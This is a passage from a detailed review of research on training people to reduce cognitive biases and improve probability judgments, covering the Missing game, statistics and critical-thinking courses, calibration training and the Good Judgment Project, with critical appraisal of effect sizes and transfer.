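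Sources report this result differently. The published version of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives 72.2% and 58.8% in its results, a relative reduction of 19%, but its abstract and discussion give the reduction as 29%. The abstract on the publisher's website now has 19%. Korteling and colleagues write that the training transferred for about 19% of the students, but that confuses the relative reduction with the share of students who changed their choice. Creative Technologies, which helped develop the game, advertises a "19% improvement in real-world decision-making" on its *MISSING* sales page, which overstates a result based on one choice in one classroom exercise.

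### Were the trained students already different?

Students chose their own sessions, so they were not randomly assigned to play before or after the case. Keen or well-organised students might have signed up for earlier sessions and also read the case more carefully. Of the 108 untrained students, 22 had signed up for a session but never came, though leaving them out made no real difference to the result.

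There was one sign of a difference between the groups. Trained students averaged 2.44 out of 3 on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions like the bat-and-ball problem, and untrained students averaged 2.18. They took this test after the case, so the game might have made the trained students more reflective, or more reflective students might have chosen earlier sessions.

Sellier and colleagues adjusted for reflection scores, grades, gender, work experience and command of English, and the effect of training was still significant. Reflection scores also did not predict who chose to race. The difference in reflection is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

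Second, they looked only at students who had played shortly before or after the case, because they expected these students to be more alike.

| Played within | Number of students | Trained who chose to race | Untrained who chose to race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days of the case | 94 | 48.0% | 72.7% |
| 2 days of the case | 75 | 48.0% | 76.0% |
| 1 day of the case | 50 | 50.0% | 85.7% |

The effect grew as the period became shorter, whereas it should have shrunk if differences between early and late volunteers had produced it. This is reassuring, but the three results are not independent, because the 50 students in the last row are also in the two rows above. For those 50 students, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 54 points. The researchers also did not preregister their analyses.

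The evidence that the effect lasts is weaker. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between students who solved the case within 11 days of playing (56.8% chose to race) and those who solved it about six to seven weeks after playing (63.2%). But the later group had only 57 students, and its rate was not significantly below the untrained students' 72.2% either. The game sessions had all finished before the later group saw the case, so their classes had no students still waiting to play. Comparing them with untrained students therefore mostly means comparing different classes.

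### Better reasoning or more caution

The game may have taught the students to test their ideas properly. Being shown their own mistakes for an hour and a half may also have made them more cautious, which would have helped because the cautious choice happened to be right.

Trained students were less confident in their decisions. Sellier and colleagues found that the effect of training remained after they adjusted for confidence, but caution could still explain it, because a student can be confident that the safe choice is best.

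The students' written explanations do not show why trained students made better choices. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (an average of 1.45 versus 2.07), and Sellier and colleagues think this explains their better choices. But as the researchers acknowledge, people tend to write down arguments for what they have already decided, so students who withdrew would naturally give fewer reasons to race. Although the game had taught trained students to look for evidence against their ideas, they gave hardly more arguments against racing (1.23 versus 1.08, not a significant difference). They also paid no more attention to temperature, which was the key to the case.

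A second case, in which the evidence favoured the risky choice, would distinguish between the two explanations. Students who had learned to test their ideas should do well on both cases, while students who had only become cautious would do worse on the second.

### Professional risk analysts

The Sirius program was meant to help professionals, though students are more convenient to test. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), including three researchers from the earlier experiments, studied experts who assess threats such as floods, pandemics and terrorism for the government of a European country. Scientists rarely get to test this group, and the researchers agreed not to name the country. Seventy-one analysts took part at a conference, and 56 completed both rounds of tests, more than half of all such analysts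 in the country. The comparison group was 118 master's students in risk-related subjects, of whom 116 finished.

They had about 40 minutes of training, with a scripted lecture on biases followed by the racing case as a group exercise, and did not play *Missing*. Before and after the training, they answered card problems and problems about causes, half of them set in everyday situations and half about national risks.

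Confirmation bias fell by a similar amount in both groups, on both kinds of problem, but even after training, the analysts gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions. They had shown less confirmation bias than the students from the beginning. The researchers had expected this only on questions about national risks, but it was true of the other questions too. Differences in age, education and knowledge of biases did not explain the gap between the groups. The government might have picked people who reason well, or years of assessing risks might have taught the analysts a habit that carries over to other subjects.

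Bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less biased than others, also fell slightly, but it was unrelated to confirmation bias. A game therefore cannot rely on players to judge how much training they need.

This study also had no untrained group, and participants took the second test minutes after the training ended. Heerma van Voss and colleagues did not measure whether the analysts' risk assessments improved. The study adds evidence that training can help experienced professionals improve on the same kinds of problem that students did. This was not obvious, since people who think they are already experts might have ignored the lesson.

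### Does it need to be a game?

The game's practice and feedback seem to matter more than its story or graphics. In Morewedge and colleagues' first experiment, half of the game group played only the first of the three episodes, and their overall bias did not differ significantly from that of players who finished the game.

A Dutch study, *Battling bias* (Poos, van den Bosch and Janssen, 2017), tested the value of the game more directly. It divided 80 people into four equal groups. Two groups worked through murder cases in a commercial detective game, *Sherlock Holmes: Crimes and Punishments*, and two read the same cases as text. One game group and one text group also received training, presented as advice from another fictional detective, Hercule Poirot. The advice never mentioned "bias" but warned against "confirmation-thinking" and "impression-thinking", and showed how to look for circumstances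 that would prove an assumption wrong.

On tests unrelated to the murders, the share of answers showing confirmation bias fell from 62% to 45% in the trained groups and stayed at 68% in the untrained groups. The untrained groups took the same tests, so practice on the tests cannot explain the improvement. This is useful support from outside the *Missing* team, although the groups were small and the final tests came on the same day.

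The text worked about as well as the game and took about two hours instead of four. With 20 people per group, the researchers could have missed a moderate advantage for either. The game was also only partly interactive, because players watched a recording of the second murder case. But the study is a fairer test of what the game format adds than earlier studies, which compared games with videos that used different examples and often gave no practice.

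Training did not work equally well for both biases. It reduced the fundamental attribution error on questions about the second murder case but not on the separate tests. It also did not raise cognitive reflection scores, which makes it a little more likely that the trained students in Paris were more reflective before they played.

Results for the other Sirius games are also mixed. According to Korteling and colleagues, *MACBETH* had no consistent advantage over a video in its first trial, which included 753 people. The game did better in two later experiments, and playing it twice reduced confirmation bias further. *Heuristica* outperformed a video on all three of the first-phase biases, but playing it again brought no extra benefit. In a separate trial, a game about anchoring and representativeness was no better than a slideshow, but combining the two worked best.

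### A general rule or a learned trick

Korteling and colleagues searched for evidence that training against bias lasts and transfers. Of the 52 articles they found, 12 met their standards. All 12 tested people at least two weeks after training, and 11 studied games or videos, mostly aimed at the same few biases. Only Sellier and colleagues' experiment met the standard for transfer, which required a hidden test of real behaviour in a different setting. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

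That is a fair summary of how little research there is, but the strict standard excluded relevant studies that tested people on new kinds of problem without hiding the purpose, as well as research on better reasoning that did not measure named biases.

They are more doubtful about what the Paris students learned. They think the game may have taught a "trick" for testing hypotheses without changing the wider tendency behind confirmation bias. They argue that biases come from the way the brain evolved and processes information, so training that really removed a bias should improve decisions across many tasks.

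But rule training is supposed to produce tricks that people remember to use in another class, days later and without a reminder. A person can learn to check for contrary evidence even if they still have the urge to ignore it. Thorndike and Woodworth's subject who learned to correct for a constant error had also learned a trick that worked on any shape.

The reviewers are right that the game may teach only a narrow skill. In the racing case, students had to find the evidence that would show a plausible idea to be wrong, much as they did in the game's practice problems. Confirmation bias also affects how people remember events and how they judge arguments about politics or their own conduct, where they have a stake in the answer, but Sellier and colleagues did not test these effects. No independent team appears to have repeated their experiment with random assignment, so the best evidence that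 a game can improve a real decision still comes from one decision made by each of 290 students.

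## Courses that teach rules of statistics and choice

If a game like *Missing* works because it teaches a rule and gives practice in using it, an ordinary class might do the same without the story or the graphics. Psychologists have studied such teaching since the 1980s. In *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, Nisbett describes one of their test problems. Catherine travels for work and enjoys good food. When she has an excellent meal at a restaurant, she usually goes back, but the later meals are rarely as good. The person taking the test has to explain why.

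First-year students almost always suggest a cause, such as a change of chef. But no cause is necessary. Suppose a city has 100 restaurants. Ten are superb and serve an excellent meal 90% of the time, while the other 90 manage it 20% of the time. If Catherine tried each restaurant once, she would have about 9 excellent meals at the superb ones and 18 at the others. Two-thirds of her excellent first meals would therefore come from ordinary restaurants, and the chance of a second excellent meal would be

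1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.43

A diner who returns to restaurants where her first meal was excellent would be disappointed more than half the time, even if no chef ever left. This is an example of regression to the mean, because one meal is a very small sample of a restaurant's cooking. According to the law of large numbers, a large random sample is more likely than a small one to resemble the whole.

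### Twenty-five minutes of training

For *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (1986), Fong, Krantz and Nisbett taught the law of large numbers to adults and high-school students in New Jersey. Some read a four-page explanation and watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn. Others read three everyday problems with worked answers, and a third group did both. Two comparison groups had no training, though one read a one-sentence definition of the law. The study had 347 participants, and the researchers assigned the training at random to small groups.

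Everyone then wrote answers to 15 problems. A rater who did not know which training each person had received judged whether the answers used a statistical idea and, if so, whether they used it well.

| Training | Answers that used a statistical idea | Share of those answers that were good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% |
| Explanation and gumballs | 56% | 67% |
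| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Both | 64% | 71% |

Good statistical answers rose from about 23% of all answers without training to 46% with both kinds of training (multiplying the two columns gives these figures). The one-sentence definition made almost no difference, so the training did more than remind people of the law.

People who have just learned a rule may also apply it where it doesn't belong. The researchers tested for this with seven problems in which the sample was already large enough. On four of them, few people in any group complained that the sample was too small. On the other three, about 16% of trained people did, compared with 10% of untrained people.

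The worked examples all involved measurable things, such as sports results, but they helped just as much with lotteries and with personal judgments, such as choosing a college. In a second experiment, with 166 students, it again made no difference whether the examples and the test used the same kind of problem. The common-elements theory can explain this if the shared element is the law itself.

But everyone took these tests immediately after the training. In 1991 Fong and Nisbett reported a study that also tested people after two weeks. They taught the law of large numbers with examples from either sports or ability testing, then gave people problems from one of the two subjects. Immediately after training, people did equally well whether or not the problems came from the subject they had trained on. Two weeks later they did better in the subject they had trained on, although the training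 still helped somewhat in the other.

Ploger and Wilson (1991) replied in *Statistical Reasoning* that most students failed to apply the training, even though the average improvement was statistically significant. Both can be true. In the 1986 experiment, the best training doubled the share of good statistical answers but left it below half.

### A telephone survey about sports

Fong and colleagues also tested whether students would use statistics when nothing reminded them of a statistics class. They randomly chose 193 men from an introductory course at the University of Michigan, then telephoned about half in the first week of the semester and the rest in the last week. The caller said she was conducting a campus survey of opinions on sports and began with genuine opinion questions. No student voiced suspicion.

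She then asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. In the first week, 16% of the students gave a statistical explanation, such as that his first year had been exceptional, and in the last week 37% did. She also asked why the leading batter often has an average of about .450 after two weeks, when nobody has ever kept that up for a season. The share giving a statistical explanation rose from 50% to 70%.

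The course had no effect on two other questions. One asked whether the better of two squash players should choose a short or a long tie-break, and the other asked for criticism of a large study of marriage and athletic performance. Fong and colleagues could not explain why. On the two questions where the course helped, the effects were about 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations, using the same conversion as for the racing case in Paris. If the effects on the squash and marriage questions were exactly zero, the average across all four was about 0.27.

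Many of the statistical explanations were also vague. In the last week, only about 14% of students gave a good statistical explanation for the Rookie of the Year question, up from 2%. The survey had no comparison group of students who weren't taking statistics, so other classes could have contributed to the improvement. But because the timing was random, the two groups probably didn't differ much to begin with, and few experiments in this field have hidden their purpose so well.

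### Noticing that a rule applies

In the 1986 experiments, people who knew a rule often failed to use it, mainly because they did not notice that it was relevant. In the first experiment, people gave statistical answers to 75% of problems with an obvious element of chance, such as a lottery, but to only 33% of problems about personal judgments. When they did think of statistics, they used it about equally well on both kinds of problem.

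A variation on the restaurant problem shows this more clearly. A businessman in Japan can't read the menu, so he drops a pencil on it and orders the dish nearest to where it lands. The statistical explanation for his later disappointment is the same as for Catherine's. Among students who had never taken college statistics, 5% gave a statistical explanation for the ordinary version and 50% for the one with the pencil. The pencil made them think of chance without teaching them any statistics. Only about a tenth of their statistical answers were good, with or without the pencil.

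Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, had already found that people are more likely to think statistically when they can see what the sample is, when chance plays an obvious part, or when their culture treats the subject as a statistical one. Many everyday judgments meet none of these conditions. For example, someone forming an impression of a new colleague over lunch is unlikely to think of that meeting as a small sample.

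American Educator's *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (2020) notes that students, unsurprisingly, use a strategy on the type of problem they practised it on, but the evidence on new types is less encouraging. Lessons in any course or game tell students which rule to use, so students may also need practice in choosing the rule. In *Learning to Call Bullsh\*t via Induction* (2023), Motz, Fyfe and Guba gave people a series of claims and asked which fallacy or bias, if any, each contained. The option of "none" discourages students from seeing errors everywhere. In a pilot in an online college course, students' scores improved on a critical thinking test with open-ended answers.

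Another approach is to teach the application directly. Dyer and Hall (2018), in *Effect of Critical Thinking Education on Epistemically Unwarranted Beliefs in College Students*, surveyed 806 students at the beginning and end of a semester. Belief in pseudoscience fell considerably in critical thinking classes that discussed pseudoscience, but not in research methods classes. The research methods students presumably learned why a health claim needs a control group, but they may not have connected this with their own beliefs. However, the result doesn't show that the critical thinking students reasoned better, since they could have just learned which beliefs their teachers rejected.

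### Two years of graduate school

Longer training gives students more chances to use a rule on different problems. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, tested graduate students at Michigan when they started and again two years later. In one question, crime in a city had fallen by 12% since its police chief took office, and students had to identify the fact that would most undermine the claim that he was competent. The best answer was that crime had fallen by 18% in the two most similar cities nearby.

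The 24 psychology students improved a great deal on questions about statistics and research methods, many of them set in everyday life, and the 87 medical students improved substantially. The 77 law students and 18 chemistry students did not improve significantly. All four groups made small gains in verbal reasoning, so the pattern doesn't look like a general benefit of studying hard. Psychology and medicine teach students to deal with uncertain evidence, which the early years of chemistry mostly don't.

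The students chose their own subjects, and people who choose psychology may be more ready to learn this kind of reasoning. But the groups in this comparison started with similar scores on these questions. The researchers also found that retaking the test after six weeks did not by itself raise scores.

A replication at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared first-year and third-year students. Psychology students in fields such as social and clinical psychology averaged 41% correct in the first year and 64% in the third. Those in experimental and physiological psychology did not improve, although they had presumably studied statistics too. Lehman and colleagues think these students had less practice applying statistics to everyday events. That fits the idea that recognizing when a rule applies takes practice, but the groups were tiny, and the researchers separated them only after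 finding a smaller overall gain than at Michigan.

In *Teaching reasoning*, Nisbett, Fong and colleagues (1987) concluded that earlier psychologists had been too pessimistic, partly because they had wrongly believed that people naturally use certain rules, such as those of formal logic. Lehman and colleagues reported that neither a training session on "if P, then Q" nor a whole course in logic helped students with Wason's card task. Yet people often solve the same problem easily when it is about permission. For example, an airport official checking that everyone entering the country has been vaccinated against cholera will look at the forms of people who are entering and people who are unvaccinated. Brief training in the idea of an obligation improved performance on the card task. Nisbett thinks that teaching works best when it extends a rule people already partly understand.

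### Rules about costs

Nisbett and his colleagues also taught two rules from economics. One is to ignore sunk costs. If you have a ticket to a basketball game but the star player is injured and it is snowing, the price you paid is no reason to go. The other is to consider opportunity costs, the value of the best alternative you give up. A job that pays well is a poor choice if you could have a better one.

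Students learned these rules in less than an hour. Two weeks later, the researchers phoned them, pretending to conduct an opinion poll, and asked questions that did not resemble the training problems. The trained students used the rules more than untrained students did. By contrast, undergraduates who had taken a single economics course used the rules no more than those who had taken none.

Nisbett argues that the rules are useful, citing as evidence that professors who follow them earn more and students who follow them get better grades than their admission test scores predict. These are only correlations, though. A careful planner might both ignore sunk costs and hand in good work.

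### A critical thinking class

The longest follow-up comes from a philosophy class at Florida State University. Its teacher, Michael Bishop, spent years removing material he considered too hard to use, such as formal logic and the rules of probability. *Crafting a Critical Thinking Course that Sticks with Students* (Bishop, 2026) describes the simple rules that replaced it. A study tested five of these rules. Three cover regression to the mean, sunk costs and opportunity costs. The fourth is not to infer causation from correlation alone. The fifth, on the gambler's fallacy, is not to expect independent events to even out. For example, a fair coin that has landed heads 15 times in 20 is not due for tails.

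In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, Bishop, Feltz and Conway describe two phases of training. In the commitment phase, students see a case so easy that they state and defend the rule themselves. In one example, someone picks one of three envelopes, finds $5 in it and keeps it without looking in the other two. Most students can see the mistake. They also learn a rhyme for each rule, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses."

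The recognition phase lasts for the rest of the semester and gives students practice in noticing when a rule applies. They work through many harder cases in which the rule is less obvious. The teacher mixes problems for different rules, so students can't assume that a problem needs that day's rule. A student who sees the need for a comparison group when judging an exercise program may forget it when the subject is capital punishment. The teacher then points to the easy case ("Isn't this like the 3 envelope problem?") and lets the student resolve the contradiction.

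The study compared 113 students in two critical thinking classes with 284 in three other introductory philosophy classes. At the beginning and end of the semester, students read short arguments that broke the rules. In one, crime had fallen by 3% after a new law, and the conclusion was that the law had reduced crime. The students rated how much reason the facts gave to accept the conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason), so lower ratings were better.

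Sixteen months later, 28 of the trained students and 66 of the others rated new arguments. In the new causal problem, water pollution had stayed the same after new regulations, and the conclusion was that the regulations had no effect. The flaw is that pollution might have risen without them. The table gives the average ratings.

| Rule | Trained: start | Trained: end | Others: start | Others: end | Trained: 16 months | Others: 16 months |
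|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4.3 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Regression | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Sunk cost | 5.4 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Opportunity cost | 5.4 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Bishop and colleagues report effects of 0.91 to 2.01 standard deviations at the end of the semester for the first four rules. For students who also took the later test, they report effects of 0.83 to 1.06, but those figures combine all three rounds of testing. Comparing only the ratings after 16 months gives effects of about 1.0 for the causal rule, 0.6 for regression, 1.3 for sunk costs and 1.5 for opportunity costs. With only 28 trained students, each estimate could easily be off by 0.4 or more, but the effects are still large for a class that had ended more than a year earlier.

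Training had no significant effect on the gambler's fallacy. Both groups already rejected the fallacy at the start, so they had little room to improve. The question was therefore too easy to show whether the rule can be taught.

### More discerning or more sceptical

A student could score well on this test by rejecting every argument, so the researchers included two arguments that broke none of the rules. One was the crime example with the added fact that crime had fallen by only 1% in similar countries without the law. During the semester, trained students' ratings fell by about 0.2 points for the two sound arguments and by 1.6 to 4 points for the four flawed ones.

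The results after 16 months are a little less clear. Trained students rated the sound argument about a practical decision at 5.6, compared with 6.3 in the other group, a gap of about half a standard deviation. They were also slightly more critical of the sound causal argument, but not significantly so. General scepticism might explain part of the gap on regression, but it can't explain the larger gap of more than two points on sunk costs.

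The students chose their own classes, which probably matters little for the immediate gains because the two groups began with nearly equal scores. It could matter more if the students who chose critical thinking were also keener to learn it. Both critical thinking classes had the same teacher, who was also one of the researchers, so the study can't separate the effect of the rules from that of his teaching. About a quarter of each group answered the final survey, and those who did may have remembered the class unusually well.

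The tests also looked much like the course. A reader of Bishop's article objected that the study might show only that students who take critical thinking do better on a critical thinking test. Bishop replied that the arguments concerned familiar issues, such as whether past losses justify continuing a war, and that the aim was to find out whether the skills lasted. That is a reasonable defence of the new problems, but students were still evaluating arguments they were given, in the same format and for their former teacher. Florida State University's announcement refers to students avoiding these biases in their personal and professional lives, which the study did not measure.

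An earlier study of 395 students, with follow-ups about four months after the class ended, had similar results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But that study had the same weaknesses and did not include the sound arguments.

### The average effect of debiasing lessons

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Across 41 of them, training reduced the likelihood of committing a bias by an average of g = 0.26 compared with control groups (95% interval 0.14 to 0.39). That would put the average trained student ahead of about 60% of the control group.

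This figure mostly covers the biases that the lessons targeted, so it is closer to near transfer in brain training than to far transfer. Near transfer from rule training is useful in itself, because the tasks involve judgment. A person who gets better at one memory test by practising another gains much less.

The quality of the evidence is poor. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every study as having an unclear or high risk of bias, and they found some risk of publication bias, so the true average may be lower than 0.26. They also concluded that nobody yet knows whether the improvements lead to better decisions outside the classroom.

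Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, said in the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025) that practice with feedback was more effective than explaining what a bias is. Overconfidence was relatively easy to reduce. Representativeness bias seemed difficult to reduce, although players of the second *Missing* game improved most on it. Those players had no untrained comparison group, which may partly explain the difference.

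### Why single studies report larger effects

Bishop and colleagues' average effect at the end of the semester was about 1.4 for the four rules that improved, or 1.2 with the gambler's fallacy included. Both figures are around five times the average in the meta-analysis. Some of that difference is probably real, because their students practised for a whole semester with constant feedback, while many other programs are much shorter.

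Another likely reason is that Bishop's students had spent months learning to spot the exact errors in the survey, and they knew who was asking. The students in the telephone survey had also taken a semester-long course, but it covered statistics in general, and nothing about the call reminded them of it. Their average of roughly 0.27 may be a better guide to what people do unprompted, although it comes from only four questions.

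The most impressive studies also attract the most attention. The confidence interval in the meta-analysis implies that its 41 results had a standard deviation of roughly 0.4, assuming the studies carried similar weight. If the results followed a bell curve around 0.26, the largest would typically be about 1.1. Part of that spread comes from real differences between programs and part from chance. A study with an effect above 1 may well describe an unusually good course, but because of the regression rule taught to Bishop's students, the next trial of the same course will probably find a smaller effect.

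## Training people to judge probabilities and combine information

A person can know every rule in Bishop's course and still be far too sure of their conclusions. Good judgment also depends on calibration and the ability to combine several pieces of evidence, or several people's opinions, into one estimate.

### Measuring confidence and accuracy

A single judgment reveals little about calibration. A general who gave himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and lost may have judged badly or had bad luck. Researchers therefore collect many judgments, group those with the same stated probability, and count how many in each group proved true.

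The table shows results from three sources. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) gives typical figures for knowledge questions. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. It also cites a figure for volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study.

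| Judgments | Stated probability | Share that proved true |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 70% | 60% |
| Knowledge questions | 90% | about 75% |
| Good Judgment Project forecasts | 95% | about 85% |
| National security officials | 90% | 57% |
| National security officials | 10% | 32% |

With perfect calibration, the two percentages in each row would match. The last row also shows overconfidence, because the officials were nearly sure these statements were false, but about a third were true. The national risk analysts tested in 2025 showed less confirmation bias than students, but these officials were roughly as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys.

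Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. A better forecaster, also perfectly calibrated, gives a 90% chance on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest. Psychologists call this ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones "discrimination" or "resolution".

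The Brier score reflects both qualities. For a single forecast it is

(forecast – outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the rain example, the forecaster who never changes the forecast averages 0.21 and the better one 0.09.

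The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by saying so. If they claim to be certain, they can expect 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse.

### Learning from feedback

In the classic training experiment, reported in *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), participants made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result. About a third of the participants were already well calibrated on some tasks before training.

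Training also modestly improved performance on several related tasks but not on two others. According to *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019), the tasks that improved were similar to the trained one and the other two were not. The original explanation was that people didn't spontaneously connect the new tasks with what they had learned, a difficulty students also have with the law of large numbers.

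Babadimas and colleagues tested whether calibration training carries over to a person's own profession. They asked 54 current and recent petroleum engineering students for ranges that they were 80% sure contained the right answer. Before training, the ranges of the 25 students in the training group contained the answer to general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses, only 42% of the time. After personal feedback and advice to give wider ranges, this rose to 59% on new general-knowledge questions. On petroleum engineering questions it was 50%, almost the same as in the untrained group.

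The researchers suggest that about half of the improvement may have transferred, since 50% is higher than the trained group's original 42%. The comparison with the untrained group doesn't support this, but it isn't decisive. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, and 72% of the untrained students had previously studied calibration, compared with 40% of the trained ones.

The same paper describes two more encouraging experiments. In 1961, Adams and Adams found that training on a series of tasks improved calibration on a separate one, though by less than on the trained tasks. In 1999, Bornstein and Zickafoose found that practice with general-knowledge questions made people less overconfident about their eyewitness memories. But it didn't improve their calibration or make their confidence a better guide to which memories were correct.

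### Better calibration or just less confidence?

If most people are overconfident, they can improve just by lowering every estimate. That would explain why Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants improved mostly after the first round of feedback and learned little from the next ten. It would also limit transfer, because lowering confidence makes judgments worse on tasks where people are already underconfident.

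Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested this in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took a commercial online course of three to four hours. In one exercise, learners imagine two ways to win $1,000. The first pays if their answer is correct, and the second pays if a wheel stops on a winning section whose size matches their stated confidence. A learner who says 80% but would rather spin the wheel is less than 80% sure and should lower the figure. The course also teaches learners to assume that their answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

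Before and after the course, the analysts answered two kinds of questions about city populations. For some, they gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true figure. For others, they judged a statement true or false and rated their confidence.

Participants began overconfident about the ranges, and the course greatly reduced this (by 1.17 standard deviations of the change in scores). But they began underconfident about the true-or-false questions, and the course made them more underconfident (by 0.37). Averaged across the two tasks, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 21 percentage points to 1. This overstates how well calibrated they became, because overconfidence about the ranges cancelled out underconfidence about the true-or-false questions.

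Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other, even though both were about city populations. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident without making them better at judging when they were likely to be right. The course would have looked very successful if analysts had been tested only on the range questions. The study had no control group, so practice may have contributed to the changes.

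Lower confidence can be valuable in itself. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had made every judgment with less certainty, and in an experiment within his study, two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. But the officials were giving quick survey answers, and analysts may be underconfident in their actual work. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit that found systematic underconfidence. Training those analysts to be less certain would make their forecasts worse.

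### Calibration games and apps

In a simple calibration game, the player answers a question, says how confident they are, and sees a score. Such games can give immediate feedback at almost no cost, but the few trials of this training have had conflicting results.

Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, ran two experiments with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose the larger of two cities and stated their confidence. One group learned only whether each answer was correct. Another also received a score for every judgment, based on a rule meant to be easy to understand, and regular reports on whether they were over- or underconfident. Neither form of feedback improved calibration, even on the task people were practising.

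Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) found a more promising result in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*. Over 11 weeks, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football. Less than 30 minutes with a more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. Because the training was generic, this is some evidence of transfer to a new subject. However, the analysis relied on matching students with similar characteristics, and the matched students may still have differed in ways nobody measured. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

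Many people practise with games that have even less evidence behind them. The online *List of Probability Calibration Exercises* links to at least ten. *New web app for calibration training* (Muehlhauser, 2018) announced a free app from the funder Open Philanthropy, which had stopped actively maintaining it by June 2024. *Quantified Intuitions*, a training website, offers question sets on subjects such as how the world has changed in 200 years. No well-known trial seems to have tested whether the app or the website improves judgments made elsewhere. They may still work, but a player's rising score would not be evidence of transfer.

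A broader meta-analysis suggests that people can improve at judging their own thinking, which psychologists call metacognition. Zhai, Yang and colleagues, in *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, combined 46 articles on many kinds of training, with 5,618 participants. The average effect was 0.49 on bias in confidence and 0.33 on people's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. These averages include trials without random assignment and are weak evidence about transfer. One study the researchers cite found that eight days of training carried over to new materials and a new task, while others found no improvement.

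### The Good Judgment Project

The largest test of probability training took place in forecasting tournaments sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the agency that funded *Missing*. Five university-based teams competed to forecast political and economic events, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report the results of all four years in *Developing expert political judgment*.

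The training took less than an hour. One lesson was to start from a comparison class, a set of similar cases that provides a base rate. For example, Chang and colleagues estimate that about 26 of 194 countries had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. An analyst judging whether Iraq had such weapons could have started at 13% and adjusted it as evidence came in. Other lessons covered updating forecasts, averaging independent evidence, using statistical models and avoiding common biases. In the first year, a separate group instead learned to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. From the third year, the training also covered political leaders and institutions.

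The table gives average Brier scores. The project used the original version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2 and, for yes-or-no questions, is twice as large as the common version that runs from 0 to 1. The last column gives the difference between the groups, adjusted for question difficulty and divided by the standard deviation of forecasters' scores.

| Tournament | Untrained (people) | Trained (people) | Improvement | Advantage in standard deviations |
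|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability training | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% | 0.5 |
| 2011–12, scenario training | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (113) | 11% | 0.5 |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% | 0.6 |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% | 0.3 |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% | 0.3 |

All five differences were statistically significant. These are impressive gains for an hour's training, especially since the forecasters made predictions for months on questions whose answers nobody yet knew.

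The four years are not independent experiments, because people who returned stayed in the same group. The researchers report results for newcomers separately from the second year onwards. Training improved newcomers' scores by 10%, 3% and 7% in those three years, and none of these differences was significant on its own. Combined, they give an advantage of about 0.28 standard deviations (95% interval roughly 0.08 to 0.47), so the effect on newcomers is probably real but smaller than the best years suggest. The analysis also included only people who had attempted more than 30 questions, and training could have affected who got that far.

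### Why the trained forecasters did better

Trained forecasters revised their forecasts more often. In the third year, they averaged 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 in the untrained group. The project averaged each forecaster's score over every day a question was open, so people who kept up with the news would score better even if their judgment was no better.

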